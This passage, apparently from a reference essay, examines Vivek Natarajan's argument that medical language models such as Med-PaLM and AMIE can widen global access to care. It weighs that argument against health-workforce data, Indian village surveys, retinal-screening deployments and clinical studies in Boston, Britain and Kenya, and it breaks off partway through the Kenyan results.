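# Vivek Natarajan's argument that medical AI can widen global access to care

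## Who Natarajan is and what he argues

Vivek Natarajan is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He works on medical uses of large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. He led the research on Med-PaLM, a family of models that answer medical questions, and he and Alan Karthikesalingam lead the work on AMIE, a system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Since 2023 he has argued that such systems could bring medical expertise to billions of people who cannot see a doctor. His condition is that nobody should release untested systems to the people who need them most.

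### From a failed app to Google

Natarajan grew up in several parts of India, among small towns and villages. In "Google's Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM2 with Vivek Natarajan", a May 2023 episode of Nathan Labenz's AI podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he recalled that seeing a doctor could mean walking 30 miles in extreme heat, losing a day's wages or going without food, and that many people around him never saw one in their lives. His recollections are anecdotal, but they show that he thinks of access partly in terms of distance and lost income, not only the number of doctors in a country.

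His undergraduate thesis in 2013 was an app, "Ask the Doctor, Anytime Anywhere", which ran on hand-written rules and older AI techniques. It "clearly did not work well", he told Analytics India Magazine (2023), and the project ended. He finished a degree in electronics engineering at NIT Trichy, earned a master's in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin in 2015, and joined Facebook's AI research group, where he worked on speech recognition and conversational AI. According to a speaker profile by Air Street Press (2026), he also led the winning entry there in a 2018 contest for answering questions about images.

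During those years his father began to show signs of an aggressive form of Parkinson's disease. The magazine's writer attributed its late detection to limited care options. Natarajan said the illness led him to return to the problem he had cared about since the app, and he accepted a job offer from Greg Corrado, who headed Google's health AI research. He told the magazine he did not plan to rebuild "Ask the Doctor" itself but expected the work at Google to lead to something very similar.

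### What Med-PaLM and AMIE do

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues described the first Med-PaLM in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (December 2022). They started from Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's general language model PaLM that follows instructions. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The team left Flan-PaLM unchanged and trained only a short numerical prefix, placed before each question to steer the model towards the kind of answer a clinician would give. Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution that the prefix had about a million parameters and took at most a few hundred expert examples to train. The team assumed that the model had already picked up the medical knowledge from the internet and needed only to learn how to use it. For Med-PaLM 2, in March 2023, they retrained the whole of a newer model. Med-PaLM M followed in July 2023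 and could also interpret chest X-rays, mammograms, skin images and genomic data.

Med-PaLM answers questions, whereas AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, asks them, as a doctor does when taking a history. It works towards a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) trained the first version partly on transcripts of American clinic visits. Real transcripts are noisy and leave out many diseases, so the team also used simulated conversations between copies of AMIE. One copy played a patient with a written case, a second played the doctor, and a third decided when the conversation was over. A fourth copy, which had the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor's performance. The doctor copy then tried again, and the improved conversations were used to train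 the next version. Each round produced 11,686 conversations covering 5,230 conditions.

The version of AMIE used with real patients in a Boston clinic in 2025 was different software. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) built it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, with no extra medical training. Its instructions took it through five phases, from a greeting to a tentative assessment and a chance for the patient to ask more questions. Throughout, it kept a running summary of the patient, the likely diagnoses and the gaps in its information. "AMIE" therefore names a research programme more than a single model, and a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

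### What he says in his own voice

In the May 2023 interview, Natarajan imagined a "pocket world class general practitioner" for billions of people. He called this his personal opinion and said that others on the Med-PaLM team might see it differently. When Labenz asked about an app that patients would use directly, Natarajan said this was the application he was least clear about. Where doctors are not in short supply, he expected AI to work for the foreseeable future as a second doctor, whose suggestions a physician accepts or rejects. Where "the standard of care is nothing", he thought it could do something profound almost at once, though only after validation. He was therefore proposing two uses from the beginning, assisting doctors and substituting for absent ones, and his claim about billions of people depends on the second.

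Natarajan made his strongest statement in August 2023, at the end of the Cognitive Revolution episode *Google's Multimodal Med-PaLM with Vivek Natarajan and Tao Tu*. Labenz asked whether a genuine AI doctor might be in everybody's hands within three to five years. Natarajan gave no date, but he named access, cost and quality as the biggest problems in health care and said that "all these things can be radically improved by AI today." A moment later, speaking of Britain, Europe and the United States as well as poorer countries, he said "solved" instead of "improved".

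Earlier in the same conversation he had said that the field was "very, very early", especially in testing these systems in real settings. The two remarks are compatible only if "today" refers to what the technology makes possible, rather than to what patients could use at the time. Taken literally, the stronger remark went beyond the evidence, since he said in June 2024 that the team still did not have enough data to show that such systems meaningfully improved the standard of care.

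He said so on The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Doctor Can See You Now*, where he appeared with his colleague Khaled Saab. It is also where he said the most about price. Labenz suggested that people would happily pay 500 dollars a month for an AI product that worked. Natarajan answered that people in large parts of India and Africa could not afford such prices, and that a technology too expensive for 99% of people would defeat its purpose, which was access "at planetary scale". He was somewhat encouraged by the falling cost of running models and by small models that run on the device itself, but thought that costs had to fall further. He also thought that the language models of 2024 were already good enough to build a system that widened access, given time and the kind of patient engineering that had gone into self-driving cars.

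In late 2023, Natarajan told Analytics India Magazine that he aimed to use AI to "democratise access to healthcare". He said that an AI doctor for billions was "no longer science fiction", and added "Fingers crossed!" He is more guarded in the first-person abstract of his March 2024 UT Austin talk, *How LLMs Might Help Scale World Class Healthcare to Everyone*. Besides using "might" in the title, he writes that language models "have the potential to act as care multipliers".

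### What he has signed with others

Natarajan shares the phrase in that title with his colleagues. On its *Med-PaLM* project site, which credits dozens of people, Google Research had looked forward to AI systems that "scale world-class healthcare to everyone". The 2024 AMIE paper ends with nearly the same words. The research papers have between 25 and 48 authors each. Natarajan is among the senior ones, but the papers are evidence of what a group was willing to sign and cannot show what he in particular believes.

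They also differ considerably in how much they emphasize access. Singhal and colleagues began the Med-PaLM paper by describing medicine as "a humane endeavor" that depends on language and complaining that earlier medical AI had made poor use of language. That opening doesn't mention a shortage of doctors. The paper does discuss health disparities, but as something a biased model could make worse. In the summary, they acknowledged that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians".

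Thirteen months later, Tu and colleagues wrote that access to doctors' skill in taking a medical history "remains episodic and globally scarce". They expected the benefits to matter most for populations facing healthcare disparities. They closed with the hope of reaching everyone, which they made conditional with the words "If successful".

*Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, October 2024) puts the goal of wider access in its title and opens with a worldwide shortage of specialists. Its main example is American, though. More than half of US states have no specialist centre for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can kill young adults. In the study, AMIE assisted general cardiologists, so "democratization" here means giving trained doctors the knowledge of a subspecialist. That is a real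 form of access, but evidence for it should not be counted as evidence that AI can help villagers who have never met a physician.

Brodeur and colleagues began the 2026 clinic study with the "ever-worsening" shortage affecting primary care in virtually every country, then turned to overwork and burnout among the doctors who remain. Scarcity, which was absent in 2022, had become the opening topic by 2026. Natarajan's influence may explain some of that change, but some of it surely reflects the shift from answering exam questions to seeing patients and the addition of practising clinicians as co-authors.

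### From a doctor in the pocket to "medical superintelligence"

The newest wording is more ambitious. According to his Google Research profile, the AMIE project aims to "build and democratize" a medical "super intelligence" that is also conversational and empathetic. Air Street Press used almost the same wording when it introduced him as a conference speaker in 2026, and both texts are written in the third person.

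Natarajan has used the term medical superintelligence himself, on a panel at South Park Commons, a technology community to which he once belonged. The transcript, *Future of Medical AI & Search*, is undated. The moderator asks about medical search from 2014 to 2024 "before we jump to 2025 and beyond", which suggests 2025, although a later question begins "In 2023". Natarajan told the panel that there would be, "in some broad sense", a generally available medical superintelligence, but he did not define it. He thought the remaining difficulties were no longer purely technical. They had to do with incentives, whether society would adopt the technology, and making sure that it did not reach only some regions or classes.

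Natarajan had already raised the idea of outdoing doctors in August 2023, when he spoke of "superhuman capacity" to interpret genomic data, which few clinicians learn to read. He had since given the idea more emphasis, but the argument about access does not require AI to outdo doctors, because a person with no doctor would gain from AI about as good as an ordinary one. Natarajan seems to agree, since he told the same panel that AI should meet roughly the bar that human practitioners meet, and complained that many people expect perfection from it.

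Asked to picture 2030, Natarajan said he hoped that waiting to see a primary care doctor or a specialist would be "practically alien" by then. He also hoped that people would have world-class expertise wherever they were, on whatever device was then standard, and that health systems would catch illness years earlier instead of making money from more appointments.

### The argument in five premises

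Natarajan has never laid the argument out formally. The version below is a reconstruction from his interviews and talks, and it uses the weakest claims that still support his conclusion.

1. Billions of people lack medical expertise because doctors are too few, too far away or too expensive.
2. For many of these people the alternative to an AI system is no care at all.
3. AI can supply expertise near the level of a doctor's.
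4. It can reach these people at a price they can pay.
5. Developers can show that it is safe and useful before they release it to them.

If all five premises are true, AI can widen access to medical expertise. The second premise makes the case easier, because a tool that is worse than a good doctor may still be far better than nothing. But under the fifth, that comparison alone isn't enough to justify releasing the tool. Someone who accepts the first four premises but doubts the fifth would share Natarajan's hopes and still have no grounds for offering the system to anyone yet.

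There is also a gap between expertise and care, which includes tests and treatment. Labenz raised it in August 2023 when he asked about access to "quality medical advice, if not care", and suggested that advice is very useful as a first step. Natarajan's reply was about "world class healthcare" as a whole. The five premises support the narrower claim about advice, and how much advice helps a patient depends on what tests and treatment the patient can get.

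## Whether lack of doctors is the main barrier to care

Three of the five premises (lack of expertise, lack of any other care, and price) depend more on where people would use the AI than on how good it is.

### What the large numbers count

*Tracking universal health coverage* (2025), a report by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, estimates that 4.6 billion people, about 57% of the world, lacked essential health services in 2023. The two organisations score each country's health system from 0 to 100, then convert the score into the share of people who receive a whole set of services at once. The 4.6 billion includes anyone who gets most of the set but not all of it, so a person can see a doctor regularly and still be counted. The score also covers things doctors don't supply, such as basic sanitation, and improvements in sanitation led the score's rise since 2000 in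 half of WHO's regions.

Estimates of the staff shortage also cover other health workers besides doctors. WHO's *Health workforce* projects a shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, up from the 10 million WHO projected in 2022. More than half of the shortage, 6.1 million workers, is in WHO's African region, according to the review *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*.

Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, arrived at a much larger number because they measured shortages against their estimate of the lowest density of each profession at which a country could be expected to score 80 out of 100 on a separate index of health coverage. For doctors, this was 23.8 per 10,000 people, according to ICT&health's *Global health workforce still 34 million workers short* (2026). By that benchmark, the world was short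 of 7.1 million doctors and 23.9 million nurses and midwives in 2023, as well as dentists and pharmacists. The team estimated each profession separately, so the results don't show how far extra nurses would make up for missing doctors.

Doctors are scarce, so the first premise is loosely true. But none of these figures shows how many people lack a doctor's advice, which Natarajan would need to know to support his claim about "billions". The shortage of nurses and midwives is also more than three times the shortage of doctors, and a conversation can't replace much of their work, such as delivering babies and dressing wounds.

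### Too few doctors, or doctors in the wrong places

A country can have many doctors while most of its villages have none. In *Two Indias*, Das, Daniels and colleagues (2022) mapped the health providers in 1,519 villages across 19 Indian states. Only 10.9% of the villages had a doctor with an MBBS, India's standard medical degree. The share was 56% in Kerala, in the south, and less than 8% in Bihar, in the north-east. Medical colleges were also concentrated in the south. By 2016 the six southern states had 152, while four eastern states with a similar share of the population had 43. The village survey dates from 2009, so the proportions may well have changed.

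The providers who worked in villages were mostly not overloaded with patients. On average they reported seeing 13 patients a day for 12 minutes each, or about two and a half hours of work, and Das and colleagues thought even this was exaggerated. Only 38% of the public doctors with the degree reported spending more than six hours a day with patients. Having more providers was also not associated with better health. Bihar had four per village and a death rate of 58 per 1,000 among children under five, whereas Tamil Nadu had 0.6 per village and one of the lowest rates in the country.

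A country can also be short of health workers when trained people are available but there isn't enough money to pay them. According to the *Top 10* review, budget cuts are likely to reduce the number of new health workers that many countries can hire.

Some of this supports Natarajan's case. Copying software is easier than persuading a doctor to settle in rural Bihar, so AI should be better at correcting a poor distribution of expertise than a lack of clinics or wages. But providers' idle hours count against his argument, because they suggest that patients may stay away from care that is already nearby. Das and colleagues suggest that people may use providers more where the quality is higher. If so, an AI system would also have to offer good care to attract patients.

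### What people use when there is no doctor

Natarajan said that in parts of the world "the standard of care is nothing", meaning that patients there ordinarily receive no care. He told The Cognitive Revolution in May 2023 that billions of people in these places had "medical information needs". He was speaking off the cuff and gave no source for the number, but the second premise depends on this claim.

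A lack of doctors did not leave most of the Indian villages in the survey without care. Three-quarters of them had at least one provider without an MBBS, and only 23% had no provider at all. Even that 23% may be too high, because Das and colleagues did not count chemists, dental workers and village health workers, who made up more than half of the 8,942 people on their original list. Villagers in an earlier study in the state of Madhya Pradesh also sought about a third of their care outside their village.

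Of the providers whose qualifications the team could establish, 68% were informal, meaning they practised privately with no formal medical training. Another 24% had degrees in Ayurveda, homeopathy or other alternative systems, and 8% had an MBBS. Many of the informal providers were long established, since about half of all the providers had practised for ten years or more. *Do qualifications matter?* (Anand, Chhajed and colleagues, 2019) notes that informal providers often remained the first point of contact for rural patients even after India launched a national rural health programme in 2005.

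Villagers had few public alternatives. *Informal rural healthcare providers in North and South India* reports 23,887 primary health centres, the smallest public clinics with a doctor, for some 640,000 villages, or one for every 27. Nurse-midwives ran another 148,124 smaller posts, but they lacked the training and drugs for general care and concentrated on mothers and children. Other countries also rely on people who aren't doctors. The countries lowest on the development index that Knight and colleagues used had 3.8 doctors, 9.9 nurses and 9.9 community health workers per 10,000 people in 2023.

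Das and colleagues assessed the quality of care available to people by testing providers on hypothetical patients: a young man with tuberculosis, a woman with pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), and a small child with diarrhoea or dysentery. They scored each provider on asking the necessary questions and choosing the necessary examinations. Informal providers in Tamil Nadu did better on average than fully qualified doctors in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh. The team tested only about 60% of the providers sampled, and they warn against overinterpreting the scores.

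If the pattern is even roughly right, many people without a doctor are treated by a neighbour who may know too little. This weakens the second premise because they already have some care, though AI could still be useful. An AI system has to do better than the person already there, and a bad one could draw patients away from a fairly good provider. But there is a great deal of room for better advice, and some of it might reach patients through the providers they already use.

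The Indian Medical Association, which represents doctors, would presumably oppose giving informal providers an AI system. It already objects to training them, as the state of West Bengal has done, saying that this is "like teaching burglars to steal better". Its influence also helped to end a scheme in another state, Chhattisgarh, to train rural practitioners in three years.

Medical AI now also has to be compared with general chatbots. In the same 2023 interview, Natarajan said he was "pretty sure" that people already took medical questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. A year later he guessed that perhaps a tenth of the population had seen GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Neither remark is data, and even if the guess is right, most of the people he has in mind would not have seen either model. Still, as chatbots spread, a specialised medical system has to be better than a general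 one that patients can use for free.

### Advice and care

The illnesses in the Indian test differ in how much advice alone can help. For a child with ordinary diarrhoea, telling the parents to keep giving fluids and explaining which danger signs to watch for may be most of the treatment. The man with tuberculosis needs a laboratory test and then months of drugs. The woman with pre-eclampsia needs to get to a hospital quickly, and a correct diagnosis does little for her if she has no transport.

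Medicines are also the largest expense for patients. WHO and the World Bank report that they account for 56% of out-of-pocket health spending in the typical country, and about 60% among the poorest fifth. Out-of-pocket health spending caused financial hardship for 2.1 billion people in 2022, pushing 1.6 billion of them into poverty or deeper into it. These figures exclude transport and lost wages, the costs Natarajan remembered from his childhood. A free AI consultation could save a family the doctor's fee and sometimes the journey, but it would not reduce what they spend on medicines and could increase it by finding more illness to treat.

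Sumanth Kaja, an emergency physician at Columbia University who sat on the South Park Commons panel with Natarajan, said that many treatments fail because patients do not understand their instructions or cannot get to follow-up care. A patient AI system could help a lot with understanding instructions, but much less with getting to follow-up care.

Google has already used software to do work that normally depends on scarce experts. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and detecting the damage early requires someone who can read photographs of the back of the eye. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Google built a system that reads the photographs, and Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used it in eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).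 The clinics were in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

The team found that social and physical conditions around the system affected how well it performed, how the nurses worked and what the patients experienced. Beede concluded in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* that developers should evaluate such tools in real clinics before deploying them widely. The study examined how people worked with the system and did not measure whether it saved anyone's sight.

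A later, larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image after the system had read it. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. But 31.5% of the patients were referred for another appointment, some because they had the disease and others because their vision was poor or nobody could grade the photograph. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists as an unanswered question whether getting a result on the spot made patients more likely to follow a referral. Without that answer, the accuracy figure is little help in estimating how many people got treatment in time.

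This kind of screening has moved further elsewhere. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a system that Singapore uses nationally in a semi-automated process. An English evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes found that software could replace the first human reader at an acceptable cost, with people still assessing every positive case. Both countries already had screening programmes and staff to follow up positive results, so the software removed one bottleneck from a service that otherwise worked.

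Defenders of Natarajan's argument can reply that advice is valuable in itself when it changes who seeks care and when. Someone who would have waited at home goes to the clinic in time, and someone with a harmless complaint skips the trip and keeps a day's wages. Das and colleagues accepted this in their own test, counting referral to a better-equipped facility as correct treatment. This is a good reply, but how much the advice helps depends on the quality of care at the clinic.

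Suppose 100 people in a district need urgent treatment. Without an AI tool, 40 of them seek treatment and 60% of those 40 get it, so 24 are treated. With the tool, 90 of the 100 are told to seek treatment, and the other 10 are wrongly reassured and stay at home. If 80% of the 90 follow the advice, 72 people seek treatment.

| Invented scenario | Seek care | Get treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No tool; clinic treats 60% of arrivals | 40 | 24 |
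| Tool; clinic treats 60% of arrivals | 72 | 43 |
| Tool; clinic can treat only 30 people | 72 | 30 |
| No tool; clinic treats everyone who comes | 40 | 40 |
| Tool; clinic treats everyone who comes | 72 | 72 |

If the clinic can expand, the tool adds 19 treated patients. If the clinic has room for only 30, the tool adds six, and 42 sick people make the journey without getting treatment. Fixing the clinic alone helps nearly as many patients as adding the tool alone, and doing both helps far more than either. The totals also leave out some harm. Of the 10 people the tool wrongly reassured, four would have gone to the clinic on their own, and two or three of those would have been treated. The example favors the tool in one respect, since it omits healthy people who go to the clinic on mistaken advice and compete for the same places. Only trials, including those in Africa and South Asia, can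 provide real values for these rates.

### Price, phones and language

In June 2024, Labenz suggested a price of 500 dollars a month, far more than Natarajan had in mind. Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution that even 500 dollars a year was "a no-go" for large parts of India and Africa. He wanted to follow the example of Google's other services, which reach billions of people partly because they are free.

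Computing may be the easiest cost to reduce. Labenz quoted seven dollars per million input tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. At that rate, feeding in a 10,000-token conversation once would cost seven cents. A real consultation would cost more, because the model also writes replies and may read the conversation many times, and any doctor who checks the result has to be paid. Saab added that speech and video cost more than text, which matters for access because people who cannot read would need the more expensive version.

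A free service still requires a phone, a way to charge it and usually a signal. Das and colleagues used mobile phones and electricity connections, among other possessions, to rank Indian households by wealth in 2009. Phones have become far more common since then, but a basic handset shared by a family doesn't give each member private access to an AI doctor. The small on-device models that encouraged Natarajan would reduce the need for a signal, though they may require a better phone.

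How well medical AI handles a patient's language is harder to judge from the outside. The first AMIE learned partly from transcripts of American clinic visits, and its ability to take a history in English is weak evidence that it could do so with a farmer who describes his pain in a regional dialect. Even a fluent system can use words that a patient has never heard, and Kaja told the panel that translation has to suit a person's education and needs as well as their language.

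Natarajan said in 2024 that the aim was "to not amplify existing disparities in care", and he repeated the concern on the South Park Commons panel. AI could improve access on average and still widen those disparities, because the people who struggle to use it may already have trouble seeing a doctor. Someone with an old phone, a weak signal and a language that few developers test is also likely to live far from a clinic, while a city dweller with a good phone probably has a doctor already.

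Giving the system to a nurse, a village health worker or even an informal provider could avoid several of these barriers. One good phone could serve a whole village, and its owner could read the questions aloud, put them into local terms and help arrange the journey to a hospital. This is less than the doctor in every pocket that Natarajan imagined in 2023, and it depends on having such a person in the village, but it would be much easier for the poorest patients to use.

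## What the studies show, and about which patients

The third premise is that AI can supply expertise near the level of a doctor's. Google tested this first with exam questions, then with actors playing patients, and in 2025 with real patients at one Boston clinic. Researchers elsewhere have studied people more like those Natarajan has in mind, mostly using other companies' models.

### From exam questions to actors

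Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. According to Air Street Press, that was more than 19 percentage points above the first Med-PaLM. The scores mattered in 2023, but they are weak evidence of how well the model would handle a consultation, because exam questions supply the relevant facts and patients often leave them out. Natarajan said that year that testing in real settings had barely begun.

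In the version of their AMIE study that Nature published in 2025, Tu and colleagues compared the system with 20 primary care doctors in text conversations based on 159 scripted cases from Canada, Britain and India. Actors trained to play patients with a given illness typed messages to AMIE or to a doctor without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. But the doctors had to work entirely by text, which is not how most of them see patients, so the comparison probably understated their ability.

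A doctor also has to decide what to do about a diagnosis and change the plan as the illness develops. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 doctors from Canada and India on this work, using 100 scripted patients who each had three visits. AMIE and the doctors could all consult British clinical guidelines. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had produced them.

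| Plans rated favourably | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall: AMIE | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Appropriate overall: doctors | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| Treatment precise enough: AMIE | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Treatment precise enough: doctors | 62% | 65% | 67% |

A precise plan names the drug, the dose and how long to take it. Software can write all this out almost instantly, while a doctor typing up notes has a reason to be brief, so part of the gap between them may reflect effort more than knowledge. Full instructions would still be useful to a nurse or patient with nobody to ask.

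The team also wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. On the harder ones, with reference material available, AMIE got 57.9% right and the doctors 47.8%. The questions were deliberately difficult, but AMIE still got more than two in five wrong. Newer general models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, did about as well as AMIE, which was built on an older model. A specialised medical system may therefore have little advantage in drug knowledge over a chatbot that people already use.

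Liévin and colleagues suggest that a clinic in a poorer country could replace the British guidelines with ones from the World Health Organization. The swap would be cheap and could do a lot to widen access, but they left testing local guidelines to future work. They wrote that the system "is not ready for real-world translation".

In August 2026 Google extended the simulations to live video, as Palepu (2026) announced in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*. A camera could show the system a rash or a swollen ankle. But simulations with actors can't show whether someone with a real illness and a poor connection would manage the consultation.

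### The Boston clinic

From April to November 2025, AMIE interviewed real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment they had already booked. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if anyone seemed at risk, the patient became very distressed, the conversation might cause clinical harm, or the patient asked. Afterwards the same doctor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. A different clinician, who could read AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses beforehand, then saw the patient as planned. Every participant used AMIE, so there was no comparison group.

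Brodeur and colleagues reported on 100 patients in their March 2026 preprint and 98 in the final version, published in The Lancet that October. Of the 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat, and two of those missed the appointment. State law barred one from a video visit because they were outside Massachusetts that day, and the other had recovered. The preprint's accuracy calculations already excluded these two.

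The supervising doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats. By the usual statistical rule for events not yet observed, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 per million chats. The rate might also differ among patients who did not know a doctor was watching.

The two versions also differ on how often a supervisor stepped in. The preprint mentions three occasions, including one when AMIE described a past operation as still to come. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the Lancet paper reports one invented statement and five chats in which a supervisor added clinical information. A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious.

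To check AMIE's diagnoses, three doctors reviewed each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included that diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. A doctor can narrow such a list with an examination or a test, but a patient alone has more trouble using it.

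The 90% figure has another weakness. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the records often contained only the judgement of the clinician who had seen the patient. That clinician could have read AMIE's list first, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses the team used to grade it. This can't explain the whole result, since accuracy stayed high in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis.

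Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage, since they could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the chat. But a system used where there is no doctor would usually lack an examination and a record too. Ordering too many tests is also a more serious fault where families pay for the tests themselves.

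Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), emphasizes that clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. In interviews, several clinicians described patients arriving better prepared. These results are encouraging, but without a comparison group they don't show how much better the visits were than ordinary ones. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) notes that Google's parent company paid for the study. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest.

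### Who could take part in Boston

Participants had to be adults who were already patients of the clinic, with English recorded as their primary language and an account on its online portal. They also needed a device other than a mobile phone, such as a laptop or desktop, because the supervising doctor watched by screen sharing. The study accepted only patients whose problem clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency, and it excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for a mental health problem.

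Someone with a phone and no doctor fails at least two of these conditions. Two of the three hypothetical patients whom Das and colleagues used to test Indian health providers, the woman with pre-eclampsia and the small child with diarrhoea, would also have been excluded. The exclusions were reasonable precautions for a first study, but they removed many of the cases in which an AI doctor would be most valuable and most dangerous. None of the Boston patients needed emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise a real patient who did.

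Even within the clinic, technology prevented some patients from taking part. Half of the participants were under 50, although more than half of the patients who came for urgent visits during the study were over 60. About 7% of those who enrolled could not finish because of device problems, and the ban on phones had already excluded others. A version that runs on a phone would remove one of these barriers, though Brodeur and colleagues found that some patients needed a lot of help getting started even on a computer.

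The illnesses would be different too. Fever and a cough call for one list of likely causes in Boston and another where malaria and tuberculosis are common. AMIE may account for this difference, but its results in Boston can't confirm that. Every patient in the study also had a doctor's appointment within days, where the doctor could catch a wrong diagnosis. The study is therefore fairly good early evidence for using AI to assist doctors, the less ambitious of Natarajan's two proposals, but weak evidence for using it where there are no doctors. The Lancet paper likewise states that its results do "not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

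The next study should at least provide a comparison. According to Air Street Press, by June 2026 Google had begun a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American online care company. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes an earlier randomised trial involving AMIE, but in that trial general cardiologists used it to assess real patients' records. A trial in online care would come closer to Natarajan's idea of medicine at a distance, though its patients would still be Americans with access to clinicians.

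A trial in China tested a similar use of another system, a chatbot called PreA. Before seeing a specialist, patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, which took a history and wrote a report for the doctor. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* gives the results for 2,069 patients. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes without it, and patients who used it also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Shortening consultations by more than a quarter could let a crowded hospital see more people. But these results are about time and communication, and a shorter visit is an improvement only if the patient does as well afterwards.

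### When people use a chatbot on their own

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2026) studied chatbot use with no clinician involved. They gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group could use whatever sources they liked.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in at most 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. The models alone were right about where to seek help 56.3% of the time, and the people using them at most 44.2%. For someone a day's journey from a clinic, knowing where to seek help may matter more than identifying the condition, and the models were not very good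 at this even on their own.

According to the University of Oxford, participants often did not know which details a chatbot needed, and the replies mixed good advice with bad. The researchers add in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that chatbots frequently mentioned the right condition, but users did not notice or remember it. Small differences between conversations could also lead to very different advice. Dudley-Nicholson, in *Not a real doctor*, describes two users who asked about the same kind of brain bleed. A chatbot urged one to get immediate help and told the other to rest in a quiet room.

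Natarajan's defenders can fairly answer part of this by noting that the participants were imagining an illness, which may have made them less careful than real patients, and that the chatbots dated from 2024. AMIE also takes a history, so its users don't have to guess which details matter. But that does not ensure that patients will understand its advice or act on it. In Boston, a doctor talked to each patient right after the chat, so the study could not show what patients would have done with AMIE's advice alone.

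In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine and found serious weaknesses in how it directed patients with acute problems. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product. Azeem Majeed, a professor of primary care at Imperial College London, warned, also in Pulse, of false reassurance in emergencies. Written cases leave out the back-and-forth of a real conversation, but in the Oxford study adding real people made the results worse.

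Other evidence is more favorable. Cotte and colleagues studied what patients intended to do, and what care they received, after using an AI symptom checker. They found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care, according to a summary by Xi (2026) on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine. The Oxford result therefore doesn't apply to every case, but it does mean that developers cannot assume users will be as accurate as the model.

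### Clinicians in Kenya, Pakistan and Rwanda

In the largest of the studies from poorer countries, clinicians, not patients, used the AI. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool called AI Consult. The tool checks what a clinician enters in the patient's record and shows a warning if it detects a possible mistake, and the clinician decides whether to act on it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

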